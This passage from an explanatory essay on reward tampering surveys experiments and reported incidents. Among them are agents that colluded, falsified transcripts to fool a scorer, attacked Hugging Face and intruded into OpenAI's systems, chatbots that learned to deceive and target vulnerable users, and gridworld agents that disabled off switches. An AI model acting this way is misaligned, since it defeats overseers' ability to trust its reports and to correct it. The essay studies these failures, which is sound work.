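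$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}.$$

The proof assumes, among other things, that an action earning the maximum score of 1 is always available. If honest answers deserve 0.2, the model scores 0.8 less than it could at each honest step. The proof is sound but doesn't go far beyond its assumptions.

The experiments tested whether models learn that action during training. They used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward came from an external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last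 two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade determined the reward.

In the selfgrade condition, Llama mostly stopped doing the summarization task. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while the external score of its summaries was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

The gap between grade and external score was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition. It was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing, so only around 0.37 can be attributed to control over the reward. Part of the rest may come from the external score, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A decent summary in different words scores badly, so even a fair grade could look inflated.

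The effect was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition and near zero or negative in the honest condition. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right but still inflated its grades. A model can therefore do decent work and inflate its grades, and a developer who looked only at the answers might not notice.

This is wireheading if the reward function includes the model's grading, as it would include any other language-model judge, because training changed how the model grades. If the reward function is only the rule "reward equals grade", then the model exploited a very bad rule without changing it. The first reading seems better, because people who use self-grading rely on the grades to reflect quality.

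The models didn't need to understand any of this, because training strengthens whatever earns more reward than average, which here included giving high grades. The study is good evidence against letting a model set its own reward, but it doesn't show whether the same models would interfere with a separate grader.

### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incidents couldn't access their scores as easily, and they worked extremely hard to get around the scorer. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and submit a "flag", a string of characters that proves success. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which made the task impossible for many agents.

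Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

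Within hours, the agents could produce valid flags without breaking into anything. Submitting one would have been reward gaming, but they thought it wouldn't work. They had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would also read each run's transcript and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

Most of the collective effort in the days before the attack therefore went into deceiving the scorer. The agents worked on three approaches:

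| Approach | Type of tampering if it had worked |
|---|---|
| Replace the target with a version that has the required weakness | Input tampering, because a true record of the attack would describe the wrong program |
| Falsify the transcript | Input tampering, because the scorer would read a false record |
| Interfere with the grading process | Reward function tampering |

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Learning how a scorer works changes neither the scorer nor its input, so the attack wasn't itself reward tampering.

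The scorer did not check transcripts in the way the agents feared. The agents falsified them in an elaborate attempt at input tampering, meant to fool a grader. But the transcripts weren't an input to the score, so even a perfect forgery would have gained nothing.

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. The agents' written reasoning about tampering was always directed at the automated scorer, not at people. But a successful forgery would also have misled people, because the investigators relied on the same transcripts.

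Some agents risked failing their own task, or did fail it, to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would be unlikely to do this. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate during some of their training, which might explain the behaviour, but the investigation did not examine how it arose.

Another reason for caution about the details is that the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

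Their inquiry covered events only through 13 July, but the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter issue *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's account that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Changing the settings was function tampering if the settings controlled how the agents' work was scored, and input tampering if they controlled what the scorer received. Retrieving the code was neither, but it would help an agent do either later.

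### How often current models cheat

News reports in December 2026 said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others. The numbers come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI safety company. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results:

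| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance. Small differences mean less, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

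The rates in the table include more than grader tampering. The benchmark also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That behavior is unwanted, but it has nothing to do with how the agent is scored. The rate of grader tampering on these tasks is therefore at most the figure in the table, and probably lower.

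Slightly older models did worse in other tests. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks where one available shortcut was to tamper with functions used in the evaluation, and found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates in AISI's cybersecurity tests, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs each. AISI counted any forbidden shortcut as cheating, including searching the web for answers and attacking systems that weren't the target. Only some of the cheating involved probing the test software.

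The ranking of models by how often they cheat changes from test to test. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR's examples include getting information about hidden tests and extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In those cases the model found out what would pass the grader but did not change the grader.

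Cheating also varies in how easy it is to detect. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. AISI found that models often didn't reason about their cheating at all, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Someone who read only the reasoning would catch many cases but underestimate the rate of cheating by an unknown amount.

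A low rate could also mean that a model recognises when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, reduced this to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

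This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model working it out. But the result is consistent with a wider benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives both 4.1%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an ordinary, unplanned flaw in the grader of a separate programming task. The progress in the December figures is probably real, at least for the kinds of cheating that benchmarks measure, but it would be a mistake to expect 4% or less everywhere.

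The rates also come mostly from agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid counts any cheating that gets past an automated check, so the results don't separate gaming from tampering. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

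Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer turned it down. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected behaviour on new problems. When given a fresh task with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model's cheating rate in solo tests therefore poorly predicts its behaviour in a team, particularly once one agent has found a working exploit.

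Evidence from everyday use is more limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and uses a language model to sort them. Of 3,607 reports, 45 (1.2%) concern tampering with tests and 87 (2.4%) concern falsified metrics. Nobody has verified the reports, and the percentages are shares of complaints, not of all the work that agents do. The reports still suggest that the behaviour isn't confined to laboratories. The true number of cases must be larger, because users can't report tampering they don't notice.

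## Systems that influenced the people or data that rate them

The models in these incidents mostly interfered with files and programs. Influence on ratings is harder to interpret, because a model can get better ratings in several ways. It can please a rater by giving the kind of answer the rater already overrates. It can change the standard the rater uses to judge later answers. It can also change what a reward model learns, even if the raters judge carefully and their tastes stay the same. Pleasing a rater is normally reward gaming, whereas changing the rater or the reward model can be reward function tampering.

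### Recommender systems in simulation

A recommender system picks the posts or videos that each viewer sees, often to get as many clicks as possible. The platform is the user in the sense used so far, because it sets the task, and the viewers act as raters. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the possibility that such systems influence their viewers' emotions to get more "likes". Everitt and Hutter add that if this is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

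Simulations show that a learner can do this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether making the learner shortsighted prevents it. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. An agent that counts only its current reward should still defect, much as a shortsighted recommender should not give up clicks today to get a more predictable audience tomorrow.

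Simple shortsighted learners almost always defected, but they often cooperated when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favours learners that profit from their own earlier cooperation, even though each one ignores the future. Even without population-based training, a shortsighted Q-learner cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it tended to be cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived.

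The same paper also tests recommenders on a toy news site, where seeing an article makes a viewer more interested in its topic and viewers who dislike what they see visit less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted viewers' interests further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. The experimenters built the influence on viewers into the site, so the result shows which learners exploit such an influence but doesn't show whether real articles have it.

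*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender that shows a viewer 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing viewer initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Every post from the opposing side makes the viewer more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

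A Q-learning agent found a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it tested what the viewer liked. It then showed left-wing viewers mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing posts. Right-wing viewers got the reverse. The agent couldn't polarise centrists and showed them what they already preferred.

A rough calculation shows why this can pay. Showing the left-wing viewer nothing but left-wing posts would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the limit, the agent could earn

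$$8 \times 0.1 + 22 \times 0.75 = 17.3.$$

However, a simpler policy earned similar totals. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best, so it polarised viewers only by chance. The Q-learning agent learned to polarise viewers each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, even though the advantage was small.

In both simulations, the experimenters could see the viewers' tastes change but could not measure whether the viewers were worse off. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They scored recommendations by the simulated viewers' tastes at the time, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random content. Some tastes made viewers' choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving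 people towards those tastes.

| Whose tastes count | Shortsighted recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The viewer's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The viewer's after random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A platform that measured only engagement would pick the unpenalised long-term recommender, which does worst by the other two standards. Its viewers got slightly negative value from what they watched, judged by their original tastes. But Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

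It is also disputed whether a recommender that does this tampers with its reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it doesn't, because the function is an explicit rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the rule stays the same. The recommender changes how the viewer responds, which is part of the transition function, so they call it "transition tampering". This seems right for a plain click counter. If the platform also wants nothing but clicks, no intended-RF condition has failed. But if the platform trains a reward model on clicks to learn what viewers find useful, a recommender that polarises its viewers is tampering with feedback. It changes the reward model too, and it breaks the condition that clicks reflect tastes the recommender didn't engineer.

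### What happens on real platforms

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned US users of the social network X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample had 4,965 people. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. The switch had no significant effect on party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

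Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

The experiment is good evidence that a recommender can change what people think, but it doesn't show that X's algorithm changed their views *because* doing so earned more engagement. The same posts could have changed views and raised engagement without either effect causing the other. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a suitable test, which compares the policy a system learned with the one it would have learned if its recommendations couldn't affect anyone's preferences. This is feasible in a simulation but close to impossible with real people. Without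 that comparison, one can't say that the algorithm broke a condition X was relying on.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied how viewers' reactions change a recommender. To encourage people to go to bed earlier, a short-video platform promoted clips between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep. In the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterward.

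According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had shown some viewers too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender learned from it. If they are right, the viewers' tastes stayed the same and only the system's estimate of those tastes changed. The platform had presumably assumed that a campaign against late-night viewing wouldn't teach its recommender how to encourage it. That assumption failed because the platform's own staff promoted the clips, so the recommender didn't tamper with anything.

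The field evidence therefore supports two separate parts of Russell's hypothesis, that recommendations can change opinions and that viewers' reactions can retrain a recommender with lasting effects. Neither experiment shows that a deployed system has learned to change people's tastes to get more reward.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot developers can also train on ratings from the people who use their products. These ratings cost nothing to collect, but the people giving them may be easier to sway than paid raters. The experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tested what a model learns from such ratings. The experimenters started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had another language model play the people it talked to. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more of what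 got a thumbs-up and less of what got a thumbs-down. They used about 128,000 different opening prompts of four kinds:

| Conversation | What earned a better rating | What the chatbot learned | Effect on the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish | Pleases |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the person out of the trip | Misinforms |
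| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that the person enjoyed in the short term | To leave out the risks | Changes |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views | Pleases |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although it contradicted the safety training and the method could find it only by sampling answers at random. Similar training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behave much worse.

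Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the experimenters repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population, in which some people's background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these people made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still single them out when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them.

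The problem is hard to notice because the chatbot targets vulnerable people. If they make up 2% of users, an auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, chance of seeing none that involves a vulnerable person. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem, since the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable people scored the same as before training. Training on feedback from paid raters carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

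Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The experimenters also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. With those conversations removed, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to ask whether the person really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

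The developer in these experiments assumes that a thumbs-up means the answer was good. In the therapy and political conversations, that assumption was false before training began, because the experimenters had written raters who reward bad answers. The chatbot exploited this flaw, which is gaming. In the booking conversations, the chatbot itself made the assumption false by hiding the failed booking, which is closest to input tampering.

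The advice conversations come closest to changing a rater. The simulated person acts on the advice, enjoys the result and rates the rest of the conversation more generously. However, this person is a fixed language model that would give the same rating if the same conversation were rerun, so nothing lasting has changed. A real person might keep the new habit. The experimenters call this setup unrealistic and tested none of this on real people, partly for ethical reasons.

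Six months later, a milder problem appeared in a deployed chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

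OpenAI was relying on its main reward signal to restrain flattery, and its own changes weakened that signal. The model then learned what the new mixture rewarded, which is gaming, not reward function tampering by the model. There is also no sign that the model changed anyone's standards, since people already liked agreement before the update.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of ordinary users liked it in a trial. Such a trial is one way a developer learns that its reward signals need correcting. If flattery helped win over those users, the model's behaviour delayed a correction, and one could call that unintentional feedback tampering. But the case for this is weak, because OpenAI doesn't report how much of the approval came from flattery.

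OpenAI wrote in its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce flattery that people enjoy now and regret later. But it could also strengthen the incentive to change people, because the chatbot gets more reward if it has made them easier to satisfy by the time they give the rating. The long-term recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated had this problem. A delayed rating is therefore safer only if the person giving it has had a chance to judge the answer independently of the chatbot.

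### A model that skewed its own reward model

Hahm and colleagues studied a case where the model in training writes the answers that raters compare, and the raters are not at fault. A comparison records which answer was better but not why. If the better answers also tend to share an irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature.

To test this, the experimenters gave Qwen2.5-7B such a habit by fine-tuning it to respond to any prompt containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. They then collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the best and worst answer to each prompt.

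Only the winning answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of these pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.12%. When just one answer mentioned "AI", that answer therefore won 99.7% of the time. The pattern was similar with human raters, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

When the experimenters showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Answers with the word received an average reward of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for those without it. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to turn rewards into preferences, a gap of 0.61 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 65% that a rater would choose the answer with "AI".

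Training against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, had the same result. The answers also got better, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded. In further tests, the experimenters replaced the word with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a wish for self-preservation. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers, without retraining the model, amplified all nine.

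The trigger phrase didn't matter. When the model had the habit on every prompt, picking the best of 16 answers still raised the share that mentioned "AI" from 45.4% to 97.2%. But the increase depended on how much better the answers with "AI" were. When they were only slightly better, the share rose from 11.0% to 33.2%, and when they were about as good as the others, it didn't rise.

These figures overstate the effect of the altered reward function alone. A model whose best answers mention "AI" will mention it more often under any reward for quality, as happened with the unbiased reward models from other sources. To separate the two effects, Hahm and colleagues trained two models that lacked this habit, using reward models built from the skewed comparisons. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These were different, smaller models,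 so the comparison with the main experiment is rough. Still, the skewed reward function clearly had an effect of its own, though probably a much smaller one than the headline result suggests.

The experimenters repeatedly collected comparisons of the trained model's answers and added them to the data. By the fifth round, the word spread through the answers much more slowly, because both answers in most new pairs contained it and the comparisons no longer favoured it. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features had the same drawback.

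### Changing the function without seeking reward

Hahm and colleagues distinguish their result from reward tampering, which they define as manipulating the reward process to optimise reward. They write that their model changes the reward function "not to maximize rewards but to reinforce undesired behaviors". Even this wording suggests more purpose than the experiment involved. The model learned its habit by imitating examples before any reward model existed, and it received no reward for the answers that skewed the comparisons.

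Answers with "AI" received higher reward once the reward model had learned from the comparisons, so a test for gain alone would flag the case. But the gain came after the behaviour and can't explain it. A definition that requires the agent to tamper for the sake of reward would therefore exclude a clear case of a model altering its own reward function. The 2021 definition can include it because it requires neither intent nor gain. The argument that reward maximisers have a reason to tamper doesn't cover it, since a model that doesn't seek reward could do the same.

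The condition that failed, which developers seldom write down, is that quality isn't correlated with any irrelevant feature in the answers that raters compare. The model's answers violated this condition, but the experimenters had trained the model to write them. Someone who wanted a chatbot to promote a brand could do the same by slipping examples into its training data, and that person would be to blame. If the habit arose by accident in ordinary training, the model would have tampered without anyone intending it. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether this happens.

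The condition also fits badly into Everitt and Hutter's formal model, which evaluates single steps. A helpful reply that mentions "AI" is harmless by itself, and only the pattern across thousands of answers is a fault.

Almost every language model would also be at fault under a strict version of the condition. Good answers may be longer or more confident than bad ones, and a reward model can learn to reward length or confidence for its own sake. In one of the experiments, even a slight link tripled the bias, so a developer can't safely ignore weak links. The practical choice is to name the features that must not affect the reward, such as brands and political views, and to test the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in those features.

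## Whether one remedy removes both motives

If wireheading and feedback tampering are one problem, one change to the agent's design should remove the motive for both. Everitt and Hutter examine two candidates. In *current-RF optimisation*, the agent judges the future by the reward function it has now. In *uninfluenceable learning*, it treats feedback only as evidence about what the user wants. One version of current-RF optimisation removes the motive for wireheading but gives the agent a reason to avoid its user. The other designs remove both motives in theory, but only under assumptions that real systems may not meet. An agent with no motive to tamper can also still do so by accident.

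### Judging the future by the present function

At step $k$, a standard agent picks the action that it expects to bring the highest total observed reward. Each later reward comes from whatever function is in force at that later step, so the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Current-RF optimisation changes one subscript:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

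Here $\Theta_k$ is the reward function in force when the agent chooses, so it is too late for the agent to alter it. Changing the function at later steps no longer adds anything to the sum. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

The small grid with one diamond and two rocks shows the difference. The last column scores each plan by the initial weights, which are −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A visit to the user would correct these weights.

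| Plan | Observed reward per step | Reward per step by the initial function |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | +1 | −1 |
| Walk around the user and gather the rocks | +2 | +2 |
| Visit the user, flip the rock weight and gather everything | +3 | +1 |

The standard agent prefers the last plan, which includes wireheading. That plan is worth only 1 per step under the initial reward function, because the diamond counts against it whatever the weights are later. Flipping a weight therefore no longer raises the plan's value.

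To plan like this, an agent needs a model of what its actions lead to. It also needs the reward function itself, or a copy it can query about imagined states, and not just a stream of rewards. It can then try out plans in simulation, where they can't affect the real reward program. The algorithm that trained Olmo 3 instead reinforces answers after a grader has scored them, and never queries a function about the future. Current-RF optimisation is therefore a proposal for agents that plan, and developers can't just add it to an existing training run.

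### Planning for one's own correction

A current-RF agent changes its plans whenever its reward function changes. It might push rocks into the goal area for ten steps, meet the user, and then push them out again to make room for the diamond. Everitt and Hutter call this *time-inconsistency*, or TI. The agent's behaviour depends on whether it anticipates these changes of plan.

A *TI-considering* agent takes a detour to avoid the user. It predicts that after a visit it will gather the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1 per step, whereas avoiding the user scores +2. It stays off the weight tiles for the same reason, since flipping a weight would also change what it later pursues. The agent therefore leaves the code alone, but it avoids its user and gathers rocks, which leaves the user worse off by 2 per step.

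Under the 2021 definition, that agent still tampers with feedback. The redesign also makes one thing worse. The standard agent was willing to visit the user because it could undo half the correction afterwards, but the TI-considering agent has to prevent the correction altogether. If the initial weights had been right, the same agent would have worked very well, gathering the diamond and guarding the weights against damage.

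In this grid, making the agent *TI-ignoring* removes both motives. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It expects to gather rocks whether or not it steps on the user's tile, so it has no reason to avoid the tile and takes the route across it, which is two moves shorter than the detour. The user then corrects the weights, and the agent plans by the corrected function from then on and gathers the diamond. It doesn't flip the weights back, because it expects no gain from doing so.

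The TI-ignoring agent receives the user's correction only because the user stands on its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go straight to the rocks and miss the correction. If the user was relying on a visit before any gathering started, skipping it would count as tampering, because the definition requires no motive. The design makes the agent indifferent to changes in its reward function, so it would also walk across a weight tile on its shortest route and cause such a change.

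The 2019 version of the paper calls a system *weakly corrigible* if its agent has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A system is *strongly corrigible* if the agent also has an incentive to keep the means of correction working and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to, such as building a helper agent that nobody can switch off. TI-ignoring agents are only weakly corrigible. They won't resist the user, but they also won't repair a broken feedback channel or shield their weights from a power cut. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether accidents or blocked corrections are the bigger worry.

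### How ordinary learners respond to interference

Some familiar learning algorithms already lean towards one design or the other. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms for agents whose chosen actions don't always take effect, for instance because a supervisor overrides them. Q-learning estimates the value of a situation by the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action that the agent's policy selects next. When someone overrides that action, Sarsa can learn from the action the policy selected ("virtual" Sarsa) or the one that took place ("empirical" Sarsa). Evolution strategies ignore this distinction and keep whatever variations of a policy earn the most reward.

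In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
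| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No learner did what its designers would want in both worlds. Those that took account of interference avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, while those that ignored it left the switch alone but drank the whisky. The same dilemma arises in the grid, where an accident to the weights takes the place of the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get both right by deciding, for each type of interference, whether the learner should treat it as an override or as an ordinary event. Someone then has to decide which interference is legitimate, much as they would when listing intended-RF conditions.

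A third test had a supervisor who simulates the agent before trusting it. The agent can do its task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw for one extra point. Real work pays 2, or 3 with the exploit, and simulated work pays 0 or 1. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in simulation, and aborts the real run at a cost of 3 points if the policy exploits the flaw there. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its runs:

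| Learner | Learned behaviour | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Choose reality, try the exploit and get caught | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose simulation and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

Honest work in reality would have earned a reward of 2. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best of the four algorithms because the supervisor can see from their failure that the reward is flawed.

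These experiments interfered with the agents' actions but not their reward functions, so they provide evidence about only half of current-RF optimisation. Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, as Everitt and Hutter suggest, but it still maximises observed reward, and the Q-learner that settled on a tile with a corrupted reward had no protection against wireheading.

### What the proof takes for granted

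The claims about current-RF agents depend on three assumptions about the reward function.

**The reward function must be private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents can read it and will trade only with partners whose goals look cooperative, the agent gains by installing a more cooperative function, even as judged by its current one. A company that also used its reward model to filter posts on its website would break this assumption too, because changing the model would change what people read.

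**The reward function must be uninformative**, meaning that it gives no information about what will happen in the world. Suppose the user corrects the diamond weight only when a delivery of diamonds is due. A TI-considering agent could flip the weight, see whether the user corrects it, and plan accordingly. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption, because they plan as though they would never observe a later reward function.

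The remedy assumes that the reward function is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the reward function that will be in force. Schmidhuber's machine, which counted reward bits in its own memory, violates this assumption, and so does any agent whose current function is in effect "the number that will come through the reward channel". Evaluating plans with the current function instead of the future one doesn't help with such an agent, because a plan to overwrite the number scores well by its current function.

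Everitt and Hutter accept that many real settings will violate these assumptions to some extent, and recommend judging each case separately. All three assumptions are plausible for a program that counts diamonds. They are harder to defend when the reward function is a person, who acts on the world, knows things about it and may well care how the agent is scored in future.

### Feedback as evidence

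A TI-ignoring agent puts up with corrections but doesn't plan for them. Uninfluenceable learning is meant to produce agents that do plan for corrections and still have no reason to bias them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines it by requiring that the learned reward function depend only on facts about the world. If $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $\mu$ ranges over the worlds it might be in, the probability it gives to a reward function $R$ must have the form

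$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

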